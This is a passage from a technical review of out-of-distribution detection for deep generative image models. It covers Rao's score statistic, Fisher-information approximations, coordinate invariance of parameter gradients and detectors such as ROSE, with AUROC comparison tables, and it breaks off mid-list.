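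SITN computes two statistics. The first, the Anderson–Darling statistic, compares the distribution of the vector's entries with the bell curve. The second is the standard deviation of the vector's power spectrum divided by the spectrum's mean. This ratio is 1 for white noise and larger when entries are correlated, because a pattern concentrates power in a few frequencies. SITN converts both statistics into percentiles of held-out familiar data and uses the higher percentile.

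The table compares AUROCs from the same flows. DoSE (density of states estimation), which is related to the typicality test, checks whether the likelihood, the latent term and the volume term are each unusual.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
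| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |

With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test does worse than chance at detecting CelebA images, because their likelihoods cluster more tightly around the training average than CIFAR-10's own. In the comparison with SVHN, the images the test scored as least typical were CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds, as expected from the wide spread of likelihoods that Guth and colleagues measured.

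Bomatter and colleagues also tested the ensemble statistic and got an AUROC of 0.332 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where Choi and colleagues had reported 1.00. Nalisnick and colleagues had already failed to reproduce Choi's result in 2019, so it probably doesn't hold in general.

Noise vectors from SVHN's house-number images often show checkerboard patterns, which a test of the vectors' length alone would miss. But large areas of uniform colour also leave visible patches in the noise, for CIFAR-10 images as well as SVHN. Bomatter and colleagues attribute these patches to the network architecture and count them as a failure, since a well-fitted flow would turn images like its training data into plain Gaussian noise. Some of SITN's success on SVHN may come from the same flaw, because house-number images tend to have uniform backgrounds.

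## The gradient with respect to the parameters

The likelihood is the density a trained model assigns to an image. One can also measure how much the model would change if training continued with that image added to the data. An image that would change the model a lot is probably unlike the training images, even if the model assigns it a high density.

Dauncey and colleagues start from linear regression, where an outlier can pull the fitted line towards itself. A point's hat value measures the strength of this pull as the derivative of the line's height at that point with respect to the observed value there. If the hat value is 1, the line always passes through the point, and if it is near 0, the point hardly affects the line. Refitting a deep generative model for every test image would take far too long, so they use the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters instead.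 If this gradient is large, one more training step on the image would change the parameters a lot.

Dauncey and colleagues expect a converged model to have gradients near zero on its training images, but an optimum only requires those gradients to sum to zero. Individual images still have nonzero gradients, which cancel in the sum. A detector therefore has to test whether an image's gradient is larger than is usual for familiar images, which requires a scale for measuring gradient size.

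### Rao's score statistic

Let $u(x) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$ be the parameter score of an input $x$. Its average over samples from the model is zero, because the total probability is one whatever the parameters are:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[u(x)] = \int p_\theta(x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\,dx = \nabla_\theta \int p_\theta(x)\,dx = 0 .$$

The Fisher information matrix is the average outer product of the score with itself,

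$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[u(x)\,u(x)^\top\big],$$

which makes it the covariance matrix of the score. Each diagonal entry shows how much the gradient for one parameter varies between samples, and the other entries show which gradients vary together. Rao's score statistic measures the length of the score on this scale:

$$R(x) = u(x)^\top F^{-1} u(x).$$

Bera and Bilias (2024), in *Three Score and 15 Years (1948-2023) of Rao's Score Test*, explain where the formula comes from. Rao was breeding mice in Ronald Fisher's laboratory at Cambridge in the 1940s and had to test whether several experiments shared the same genetic parameters. For a single parameter, the best test against small departures uses the slope of the log-likelihood. With several parameters there is a slope in every direction $\delta$, so Rao divided each squared slope by its variance and took the largest result:

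$$\max_\delta \frac{(\delta^\top u)^2}{\delta^\top F\,\delta} = u^\top F^{-1}u .$$

The division matters because gradients in a deep network differ greatly in size. If one parameter's gradient is usually around 1,000 and another's is around 0.001, the second has almost no effect on the plain norm of the parameter score. This norm also depends on the units of the parameters, while $R$ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of parameters. The average of $R$ over samples from the model is the number of parameters, $P$.

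For linear regression with noise of variance 1, $R = N r^2 h$, where $N$ is the number of data points, $r$ is the distance of the new point from the line and $h$ is its leverage (hat value). $R$ is high only if the point has high leverage and the line fits it badly. A point far out on the line has high leverage but would not change the fit.

With many observations, the summed score is close to Gaussian, so the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $P$ degrees of freedom (the distribution of a sum of $P$ squared independent standard normal variables). Dauncey and colleagues also apply this to single images, but a single image's score may be far from Gaussian, so a threshold based on held-out images is safer than one from a chi-squared table.

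### Four tests, three of which need a refit

Bergamin and colleagues compare the score test with three related tests of whether the trained parameters $\theta_0$ suit some new inputs. In the table, $\ell(\theta)$ is the log-likelihood of the new inputs, $\hat\theta$ is the parameter setting that maximises it, and $I$ is the Fisher information matrix for all $n$ new inputs together, which equals $nF$.

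| Test | Statistic | What it measures | Refit needed | Matrix needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | $2(\ell(\hat\theta)-\ell(\theta_0))$ | gain in log-likelihood from refitting | yes | no |
| Wald | $(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^\top I(\hat\theta)(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$ | how far refitting moves the parameters | yes | yes |
| Score | $\nabla\ell(\theta_0)^\top I(\theta_0)^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta_0)$ | slope at the trained parameters | no | yes |
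| Gradient | $\nabla\ell(\theta_0)^\top(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$ | slope multiplied by the move | yes | no |

The second test goes back to Wald (1943), in *Tests of statistical hypotheses concerning several parameters*. Terrell proposed the last in 2002. Its advantage, according to Vargas, Ferrari and Lemonte (2012) in *Gradient statistic*, is that it is simple to compute and doesn't involve the information matrix.

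Bera and Bilias illustrate three statistical tests with a dog that may need more obedience training. One can compare its behaviour on and off the leash (the likelihood-ratio test), watch it only off the leash (the Wald test), or keep it on the leash and measure how hard it pulls (Rao's score test).

Refitting a deep model to a single test image is a problem because a flexible network can fit nearly any image, familiar or not. This is why likelihood regret refits only a VAE's encoder. Bergamin and colleagues tried stopping the refit after a few steps for the Wald and gradient statistics, but found the updates too unstable to use. The score test avoids refitting and needs only one backward pass through the trained network, as in an ordinary training step.

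So the reason for choosing it is convenience. In large samples and for small departures, the four tests agree to a first approximation, and *The local power of the gradient test* (2010) found none uniformly more powerful than the others. For a Gaussian with unknown mean, they coincide exactly.

For large departures the score test can fail completely. Bera and Bilias give the example of the Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with very heavy tails. For one observation at distance $d$ from the centre, the score statistic for the location is

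$$R = \frac{8d^2}{(1+d^2)^2}.$$

For a Cauchy distribution with scale 1, the squared gradient with respect to the centre, divided by the Fisher information, averages 1 over ordinary samples. It is 2 at a distance of 1 from the centre, but only 0.08 at 10 and 0.0008 at 100. An extreme outlier has a small gradient because the tails are so heavy that a small shift of the centre would hardly make the outlier more probable. PixelCNN++ is less affected, since the gradient with respect to the centre of its logistic curves levels off with distance instead of falling towards zero.

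The test is also mismatched to its use here, because its alternative hypothesis is that the new inputs come from the same network with different weights. House numbers may not correspond to any setting of the weights, and the theory does not guarantee good power against data from outside the model family.

### The gain from refitting with one more image

Choi, Yoon and colleagues arrive at the same statistic without any hypothesis test. They imagine refitting the model on all $N$ training images plus the test image $\tilde x$, so that the training images keep the model from collapsing onto the new one. Let $L(\theta)$ be the log-likelihood of the training set and $\theta_0$ the parameters that maximise it. The gain from refitting is

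$$G(\tilde x) = \max_\theta\big[L(\theta) + \log p_\theta(\tilde x)\big] - \big[L(\theta_0) + \log p_{\theta_0}(\tilde x)\big].$$

Suppose the refit moves the parameters by $\Delta$. At $\theta_0$ the training log-likelihood has no slope, so to second order it only loses, by about $\tfrac N2\Delta^\top F\Delta$. The test image contributes its slope, $u(\tilde x)^\top\Delta$. It also has a curvature of its own, but that is one image's curvature against $N$ others, and Choi, Yoon and colleagues drop it. This leaves

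$$G \approx \max_\Delta\Big[u^\top\Delta - \tfrac N2\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta\Big], \qquad \Delta^* = \tfrac1N F^{-1}u, \qquad G \approx \frac{R(\tilde x)}{2N}.$$

The gain is approximately the score statistic divided by twice the size of the training set. In a Gaussian model with unknown mean, the exact gain is $R/(2(N+1))$, so the approximation is very accurate there. With 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training images, the gain from adding a typical image would be only about 0.03 nats.

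The KL divergence between the models before and after the refit is about $\tfrac12\Delta^{*\top}F\Delta^* = R/(2N^2)$. A high score statistic therefore means that the image would change the model's *distribution* a lot, and not just its weights, which can move far without changing the distribution much.

The refitting argument rests on three assumptions, each of which is doubtful for deep models. The first is that the parameters are optimal for the training set. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, question whether detection depends on this. They stopped training Glow models early and found that detectors built on layer-by-layer gradient norms mostly worked as well as with fully trained models, or better. If the refitting argument explained why gradient detectors work, we would expect early stopping to hurt them.

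The second assumption is that the curvature of the training log-likelihood equals $NF$. This holds when the model's distribution matches the data's. Under the same condition, averaging over training images, as Choi, Yoon and colleagues do, gives the same result as averaging over model samples, as in the definition of $F$. Image models match their data only roughly, so both equalities are approximate.

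Finally, one image's curvature is negligible only in directions where the training images constrain the parameters. Some weights may matter only for patterns that the training set lacks. The corresponding entries of $F$ are then close to zero, and an image with those patterns gets a very large value of $R$. This value correctly flags the image as unfamiliar, but it no longer estimates the gain. In the extreme case, $F$ has no inverse. Bergamin and colleagues note that this can happen in deep models because different weights can produce the same distribution. Practical detectors have to approximate $F$ anyway because of its size.

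### How a change of coordinates reorders densities

A further argument for the gradient starts from a defect of the density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that an image file is only one way of writing down a scene. The same picture can be stored as red, green and blue values, or as hue, saturation and brightness, with no information lost. Whether it is an anomaly should not depend on this choice, at least when the model is perfect. But densities do depend on it. An invertible map $T$ that turns $x$ into $t = T(x)$ changes them by a determinant, like the one in Glow's volume term:

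$$p_{\mathcal T}(t) = p_{\mathcal X}(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

Le Lan and Dinh show how far this can go. A suitable map turns nearly any distribution into a uniform one, where every point has density 1. Bishop's rule then has nothing to rank, and the typicality test passes everything. Other maps can impose *any* ranking. Take a positive continuous function $r(x)$, bounded away from zero, keep all coordinates except the last, and replace the last with

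$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_{<D},\,t)}{r(x_{<D},\,t)}\,dt .$$

The density at the new point is $r(x)$. Fixing the shape of the distribution in advance doesn't help. In two or more dimensions, there is always a map that leaves the overall distribution (say, a standard Gaussian) unchanged but exchanges the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier. The map swaps the two points with a rotation that affects only their neighbourhood.

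To show that the problem doesn't require contrived coordinates, Le Lan and Dinh give an example in ordinary colour values. Nearly all pixels are shades of black, spread over a cube with sides of 10 brightness levels. About one in 1,001 is white, within a cube with sides of 1. (The paper prints this share as $1001^{-3}$, but the densities it states require $1/1001$.) The black pixels are a thousand times more common but fill a thousand times the volume, so both kinds have a density of about 0.001. A person would easily spot a few white dots on black as anomalies, but a density threshold can't separate them from the background.

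Dauncey and colleagues measured the effect on real photographs by computing how much the log-density of the first 20 CIFAR-10 test images changes between red-green-blue (RGB) and hue-saturation-value (HSV) coordinates. The calculation requires no model, because the determinant is the same for every density. The change ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. A uniform shift would be harmless, but the spread of 1.58 between images exceeds the gap of 1.075 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the original Glow experiment.

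The conversion multiplies the density at each pixel by $6V^2S$, where $V$ is the pixel's brightness and $S$ its saturation, both between 0 and 1. Grey and dark images therefore lose the most density. Dauncey and colleagues did the calculation only for CIFAR-10 images, so it shows that the density ranking of individual images can change, but it doesn't show that the ranking of the two datasets would.

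Coordinates can't be the whole cause of the paradox either. PixelCNN++ assigns true probabilities to discrete images, and these don't change when the colours are relabelled one to one, yet it still ranks SVHN above CIFAR-10. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their construction doesn't carry over directly to discrete data, but add that the choice of what counts as a distinct value is also arbitrary. Their argument also requires a density above zero everywhere, so it wouldn't apply if CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't overlap at all, as Zhang and colleagues believe. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the separation is so clean, since any Gaussian noise on the images would remove it.

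### Why the parameter score stays the same

A ratio of two densities escapes the problem, because both contain the same determinant and it cancels. The parameter score escapes it for the same reason, since it compares the model with a copy of itself whose parameters differ very slightly. Dauncey and colleagues prove this in two lines. Taking logarithms in the change-of-variables formula gives

$$\log p^\theta_{\mathcal T}(t) = \log p^\theta_{\mathcal X}(x) - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right| .$$

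The determinant depends on the image and the map but not on $\theta$, so it disappears on differentiation:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p^\theta_{\mathcal T}(t) = \nabla_\theta \log p^\theta_{\mathcal X}(x).$$

The Fisher information matrix and the score statistic are computed only from such gradients, so they don't change either. The proof also works for the likelihood bound of a VAE. Changing the coordinates of the image shifts the bound by the same determinant term and doesn't change the encoder's distribution over latent vectors, so the bound's gradients with respect to both networks' parameters stay the same.

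Gradient descent from the same starting weights therefore follows the same path in either coordinate system. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that this is why maximum likelihood can train good image generators even though the value of the likelihood is a poor guide to whether an image resembles the training data.

This result applies only to one family of distributions written in two ways. Converting CIFAR-10 to HSV and training a new Glow on it produces a different family, because the convolutions and coupling layers now act on different numbers, and the new model's gradients may rank images differently. Dauncey and colleagues warn that computing the gradient does not remove a model's built-in assumptions about which images are close to each other, since the parameters often encode these. Invariance also doesn't show that a detector is accurate, since a detector that gives every image the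 same score is invariant too.

### Two images from the positive corner

Bergamin and colleagues compare the score test with the typicality test on a model simple enough for exact calculation. The data follow a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, and the model is a Gaussian with unknown mean $\theta$ that has learned the correct value, $\theta_0 = 0$. The score of an input is then $u(x) = x$, and $F$ is the identity matrix. For two inputs they use

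$$T_{\text{score}} = \|x_1+x_2\|^2, \qquad T_{\text{typ}} = \left|\frac{\|x_1\|^2+\|x_2\|^2}{4} - \frac D2\right| .$$

(The definition of the score statistic implies a factor of ½ in the first formula, but this would halve the values and their spread alike.)

The unfamiliar data come from the same Gaussian, restricted to points whose coordinates are all positive. An ordinary sample in 3,072 dimensions falls in this region with probability $2^{-3072}$. The restriction affects only the signs of the coordinates, and $T_{\text{typ}}$ depends only on their squares, so it has exactly the same distribution for familiar and unfamiliar pairs, and the typicality test cannot distinguish them.

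The score statistic does respond. Each coordinate now has a mean of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ instead of 0, and two positive vectors reinforce each other when added:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x_1+x_2\|^2 = \underbrace{2D}_{6{,}144} + \underbrace{2D\cdot\tfrac{2}{\pi}}_{\approx\,3{,}911} .$$

Familiar pairs have only the first term, with a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2D} \approx 157$. The unfamiliar pair's value is about 25 standard deviations too high.

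An input at the origin, by contrast, passes the score test but fails the typicality test. Its score is zero, the smallest possible value, and the score test flags only high values. The typicality statistic for a single input is $\big|\|x\|^2/2 - D/2\big|$, which is 1,536 at the origin, while the standard deviation of $\|x\|^2/2$ on familiar data is 39. Bergamin and colleagues conclude that the two tests are complementary and combine them in their detector.

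### The Fisher kernel

The extra 3,911 comes entirely from the product of the two inputs, $2\,x_1^\top x_2$. For a general model, the corresponding product is the Fisher kernel, which Bergamin and colleagues trace to Jaakkola and Haussler:

$$k(x,y) = u(x)^\top F^{-1}u(y).$$

A kernel measures similarity. Under this one, two images are similar if their parameter gradients point in the same direction after rescaling. In the Gaussian example, the kernel averages 1,956 for two inputs from the positive corner. For two ordinary inputs, it averages 0 with a standard deviation of 55.

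Any kernel maps inputs to feature vectors, and the maximum mean discrepancy between two sets of data is the distance between their average feature vectors. For the Fisher kernel, the feature vector of an input $x$ is $F^{-1/2}u(x)$. At the optimum, these vectors average to zero over the training set, so the distance from the training set to a single test image is $\sqrt{R(x)}$. If the only feature is the log-likelihood, the maximum mean discrepancy gives the typicality test. The score test and the typicality test therefore differ only in whether they average the gradient of the log-likelihood or its value.

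Both can miss a change of distribution entirely. In the Gaussian model, any distribution with a mean of zero has an average score of zero, whatever its shape, so a large batch from it would look no further away than in-distribution data.

### One image at a time

Both images in the two-image example come from the same unfamiliar source. With only one image, the score statistic in this model is

$$R(x) = \|x\|^2 = -2\log p(x) - D\log 2\pi ,$$

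so it ranks inputs *exactly* as low likelihood does. A single input from the positive corner passes both tests. Unfamiliar data with half the variance have a squared length of about 1,536, where familiar data have about 3,072, and their AUROC is close to 0 under the score statistic, just as it is under the likelihood. Taking the gradient therefore gives no built-in protection against the paradox.

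A richer model doesn't automatically help. Suppose the Gaussian also has a common standard deviation $\sigma$ as a parameter, which it has learned correctly as 1. The score statistic gains a second term:

$$R(x) = \|x\|^2 + \frac{(\|x\|^2-D)^2}{2D} = \frac{\|x\|^4}{2D} + \frac D2 .$$

This still grows with $\|x\|$, so the ranking stays the same. The new term alone is a rescaled square of the typicality statistic, and it averages 1 for familiar inputs but reaches 1,536 at the origin. The gradient contains the information needed to flag the origin, but summing over all parameters hides it, because the total contribution of the 3,072 mean parameters falls by 3,072 there.

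Deep models have parameters that act like $\sigma$. In a flow's coupling layers, the log-likelihood contribution of a pixel with prediction error $e$ has the derivative $1 - e^2\exp(2s)$ with respect to the log-scale $s$. For familiar images, these derivatives are positive at some pixels and negative at others, so they roughly cancel in the gradient for any weight that adjusts $s$ across the whole image. If an image is easier to predict than the model allows for, most are positive and they add up. Being easy to predict, which gives a house number its high likelihood, could therefore also give it a large gradient in those weights. The size of the gradient depends on the network, which may already have raised $s$ as far as it should in smooth areas.

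## Detectors built on parameter gradients

Computing the score statistic $R(x) = u(x)^\top F^{-1}u(x)$ exactly is infeasible for a large deep model, because the Fisher information matrix $F$ has one row and one column for every parameter. The Glow model that Dauncey and colleagues use has about 44 million parameters, so storing its matrix at four bytes per entry would take about 7,700 terabytes. Inverting the matrix would take on the order of $10^{23}$ operations, because the work grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

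More computing power would not make it possible to invert an estimate of $F$ from 50,000 images. The estimate is an average of 50,000 outer products, so its rank is at most 50,000, but a matrix with 44 million rows needs rank 44 million to have an inverse. Practical detectors therefore replace $F$ with something much smaller.

### Replacements for the Fisher information matrix

The crudest replacement is the identity matrix, which makes $R(x)$ the squared norm of the gradient. The parameters with the largest gradients then dominate $R(x)$.

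A diagonal matrix corrects for that by dividing each squared gradient by its own average. Bergamin and colleagues use

$$R_{\text{diag}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{u_i(x)^2}{D_i+\varepsilon}, \qquad D_i = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N u_i(x_n)^2,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, the average runs over the $N$ training images and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero. The definition of $F$ calls for samples from the model, but PixelCNN++ generates images one pixel at a time, so sampling thousands of them is slow. Dauncey and colleagues object to the $\varepsilon$. Some layers have gradients far below $10^{-8}$, and adding $\varepsilon$ to the denominator all but removes them from the sum.

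The Kronecker-factored approximation keeps some of the correlations. Take a fully connected layer with input $h$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights is then the outer product $h\delta^\top$. If $h$ and $\delta$ vary independently of each other, the layer's block of $F$ splits into two small matrices:

$$F_{\text{layer}} \approx \mathbb{E}[hh^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top].$$

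The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Choi, Yoon and colleagues use a refinement called EKFAC, which takes the main directions of variation from this product but measures the variance along each one from the actual gradients.

Dauncey and colleagues instead use a single constant for each layer. The table shows what each choice discards and how many numbers it stores for a layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs.

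| Replacement for $F$ | What it discards | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| None (full matrix) | nothing | 25.6 billion |
| Kronecker-factored (EKFAC) | correlations between layers, and some within a layer | 480,000 |
| Diagonal | all correlations | 160,000 |
| One constant per layer | all correlations, and differences in scale within a layer | 1 |
| Identity | all correlations and all differences in scale | 0 |

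To justify the constant, Dauncey and colleagues estimated small pieces of $F$ for a Glow trained on CelebA, using 1,024 generated images and about 50 random weights from each of two layers. The diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the others. This gives only limited support for ignoring the off-diagonal entries, because each row has 49 of them with 50 weights, and their sum is almost ten times as large as the diagonal entry unless their signs cancel. Large diagonal entries also don't justify treating those entries as equal. For that, Dauncey and colleagues rely on the observation that weights in the same layer tend to have gradients of similar size.

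A better approximation of the matrix may not make a much better detector. Choi, Yoon and colleagues tested their detector on a VAE trained on FashionMNIST. On a mixture of unfamiliar datasets, it had an AUROC of 0.980 with a diagonal matrix and 0.998 with EKFAC. The difference was larger for random noise (0.885 against 0.992). The detector still worked when they estimated the matrix from only ten images.

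Computing the gradients also takes extra computation, because these detectors need each image's gradient separately and deep learning software normally adds up the gradients of a whole batch. Bergamin and colleagues looped over the images one by one, including the entire training set.

### ROSE

Choi, Yoon and colleagues call their detector ROSE, for "robust out-of-distribution detection score". It works layer by layer:

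1. For each layer, estimate the EKFAC factors from training images.
2. Compute the layer's score statistic for the training images and record its mean and standard deviation.
3. For a test image, run one backward pass, compute every layer's statistic and express it in standard deviations above that layer's mean.
4. Replace negative values with zero and take the largest value over all layers.

Because of the last step, one layer with unusually large gradients is enough to flag an image, while unusually small gradients are ignored. The table gives AUROCs. Regret is likelihood regret, and the PNG column uses Glow's bits per dimension minus the image's compressed size as the score. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters in MNIST's format.

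| Trained on | Unfamiliar data | VAE: likelihood | VAE: regret | VAE: ROSE | Glow: PNG | Glow: ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.161 | 0.964 | 0.995 | 0.922 | 0.562 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 0.626 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.496 | 0.518 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.081 | 0.953 | 0.907 | 0.882 | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.428 | 0.682 | 0.778 | 0.697 | 0.694 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.595 | 0.513 | 0.526 | 0.759 | 0.730 |
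| CIFAR-10 | One colour | 0.277 | 0.995 | 0.973 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixture of ten datasets | 0.246 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.932 | 0.932 |

ROSE fixes the reversal on SVHN, and no entry falls below 0.5. But the entries for scenes (0.526) and Japanese characters (0.518) are close to chance, and the VAE's plain likelihood does better on scenes. These weak results are hard to see in the last row's mixture because seven of its ten datasets are greyscale images, noise or single colours, which differ from CIFAR-10 in obvious ways. Choi, Yoon and colleagues did not test CIFAR-100.

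ROSE held up well in the brightness experiment where the background ratio had failed. Its AUROC stayed between 0.774 and 0.976 as the CelebA faces went from very dark to very bright. It was also much faster than likelihood regret, processing about 110 images per second on one graphics card compared with about 2.5.

On the VAE, Choi, Yoon and colleagues compute the gradient only for the convolutional layers of the encoder. A VAE's true log-likelihood doesn't depend on the encoder, so the true parameter score for those layers is zero. The computed gradient is nonzero only because it is taken on an estimate of the likelihood, and a better encoding would improve that estimate. On VAEs, ROSE is therefore closer to a one-step version of likelihood regret than to Rao's score test, which may be why ROSE and likelihood regret have similar strengths and both fail on scenes.

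For Glow, ROSE uses only the $1\times1$ convolutions, with a diagonal matrix to save time. Including all convolutional layers raised the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST from 0.562 to 0.733, and for KMNIST from 0.518 to 0.787, but it lowered the AUROC for SVHN from 0.951 to 0.835 and for single-colour images from 0.996 to 0.852. Someone deploying ROSE would have to choose the layers without knowing which kind of unfamiliar data to expect.

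### Combining the score test with the typicality test

Bergamin and colleagues compute one score statistic for the whole model and combine it with the typicality test, since each can catch inputs that the other misses. The two statistics have different scales, so the method converts both into p-values before combining them:

1. Go through the training set once and record the average log-likelihood and the average squared gradient of each parameter.
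2. Compute both statistics for every image in a held-out set of familiar data.
3. For a test image, let $p_T$ be the share of held-out images with a higher typicality statistic, and $p_S$ the share with a higher score statistic.
4. Combine them with Fisher's method, $X^2 = -2(\ln p_T + \ln p_S)$, and flag the image if $X^2$ is large.

If the two statistics are independent, $X^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom for familiar images. The combined p-value then has a simple form:

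$$p = q\,(1-\ln q), \qquad q = p_T\,p_S .$$

Two p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.017, which is stronger evidence than either alone. But a p-value of 0.01 from one test and an uninformative 0.5 from the other combine to 0.031, which is weaker evidence than the 0.01 alone. The independence assumption looks reasonable, at least for a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, where the correlation between the two statistics was −0.014.

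The table gives AUROCs for single images. Bergamin and colleagues tested two versions each of PixelCNN++ and Glow, and the table shows the first version they list of each.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar data | Model | Likelihood | Gradient norm | Typicality | Score statistic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | PixelCNN++ | 0.076 | 0.871 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | Glow | 0.197 | 0.890 | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 |
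| FashionMNIST | MNIST | Hierarchical VAE | 0.262 | 0.871 | 0.488 | 0.958 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 0.155 | 0.801 | 0.646 | 0.641 | 0.683 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Glow | 0.063 | 0.859 | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Hierarchical VAE | 0.064 | 0.807 | 0.868 | 0.734 | 0.860 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PixelCNN++ | 0.515 | 0.531 | 0.546 | 0.536 | 0.556 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Glow | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.584 |
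| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Hierarchical VAE | 0.534 | 0.528 | 0.549 | 0.580 | 0.588 |

The combination usually performs close to the better of the two tests and sometimes exceeds it. It is mainly useful for avoiding reliance on the weaker test, since typicality fails on FashionMNIST with two of these models and the score statistic does worse on SVHN. No method gets far above chance on CIFAR-100. Giving the detector two images from the same source helps on the easier pairs, raising PixelCNN++ from 0.937 to 0.993 on MNIST and from 0.683 to 0.780 on SVHN, but it stays at about 0.55 on CIFAR-100.

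The paper gives conflicting figures for the hierarchical VAE on FashionMNIST. The main results are 0.262 for the likelihood, 0.488 for typicality and 0.938 for the combination. The appendix gives 0.065, 0.834 and 0.971 for what appears to be the same model, with identical values for the gradient norm and the score statistic. The main figures are probably right. When Bergamin and colleagues retrained the model five times, the averages were close to them, at 0.249, 0.506 and 0.922, with standard deviations of at most 0.025. Havtorn and colleagues' likelihood result for a similar model, 0.268, is also close to the main figure.

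### Controlling the share of false alarms

P-values let one choose a threshold without unfamiliar data. Someone cleaning a dataset might want at most 10% of the images they discard to be familiar. The expected value of this share is the false discovery rate, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it at or below a chosen level $\alpha$. The procedure sorts the p-values of all $n$ images from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $\alpha k/n$, and discards the first $k$ images.

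When the model was trained on FashionMNIST and the test data included MNIST digits, the procedure worked as intended, and it missed few digits at low values of $\alpha$. When the model was trained on CIFAR-10, the procedure was useless for $\alpha$ below 0.2, where it flagged only five images, all of them in-distribution.

Those five may be an artefact of how the method computes p-values. Bergamin and colleagues used 3,000 CIFAR-10 test images for calibration, which left 7,000 to test. By chance, about 2.3 of the 7,000 should exceed every calibration image on a given statistic, or about 4.7 over both statistics. Such an image gets a p-value of zero, so the procedure rejects it at any $\alpha$. Counting the test image among the calibration images would remove this problem, because the smallest possible p-value would then be 1/3,001. It wouldn't help find the house numbers, because a detector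 with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.87 can't separate them cleanly.

### How the plain gradient norm fails

The plain gradient norm isn't a safe detector, even though it does well in some of Bergamin and colleagues' tests. When the models are trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN is the unfamiliar data, it beats the score statistic in all five models they tested, despite ignoring the Fisher information matrix. The problem appears when the datasets are swapped. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on SVHN with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, a pair on which the plain likelihood works.

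| Model | Likelihood | Gradient norm | Gradient norm, mean subtracted | Typicality | Score statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.982 | 0.267 | 0.319 | 0.959 | 0.954 |
| Glow (RMSProp optimiser) | 0.992 | 0.918 | 0.932 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| Glow (Adam optimiser) | 0.991 | 0.566 | 0.710 | 0.978 | 0.964 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.994 | 0.101 | 0.451 | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The gradient norm fails for PixelCNN++ and the hierarchical VAE in the same way as likelihood, because it ranks SVHN and CIFAR-10 in the same order whichever one the model was trained on. When PixelCNN++ is trained on CIFAR-10, an SVHN image has a larger gradient norm than a CIFAR-10 image in about 80% of pairs. When it is trained on SVHN, the SVHN image still has the larger norm in about 73% of pairs. For the hierarchical VAE, the figures are 81% and 90%. The norm therefore looks like a good detector only when the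 out-of-distribution dataset is the one with the larger gradients.

Smoothness could also produce this ranking. The gradient of a Gaussian's log-density with respect to its mean is $(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$, whose typical size is $1/\sigma$. In a smooth area the model predicts the next pixel with a narrow distribution, so $\sigma$ is small and even an ordinary error produces a large gradient. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models. If it holds, the norm partly measures the same simplicity that makes the likelihood misleading.

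For the column with the mean subtracted, Bergamin and colleagues subtract the average gradient of the training images before taking the norm. At an exact optimum that average would be zero and subtracting it would change nothing, but here it raises the hierarchical VAE's result from 0.101 to 0.451, which suggests that the model was some way from an optimum.

Dividing by the diagonal of $F$ fixes the problem in all four models, which is the best argument for using it. But the score statistic also fails in some cases. With a mixture of 100 Gaussians trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on SVHN is 0.329, only slightly better than the likelihood's 0.237. This is roughly what we would expect from the single-Gaussian calculation, where the score statistic computed from one image gives the same ranking as low likelihood.

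### Layer-wise gradient norms

Dauncey and colleagues start from the observation that gradients differ in size by orders of magnitude between layers. A single norm for the whole model reflects only a few dominant layers, and the others may hold useful information. Their detector therefore treats each layer's norm as a separate measurement:

1. For an input, or a small batch of inputs from one source, run one backward pass and compute the squared gradient norm $f_j$ of each layer $j$.
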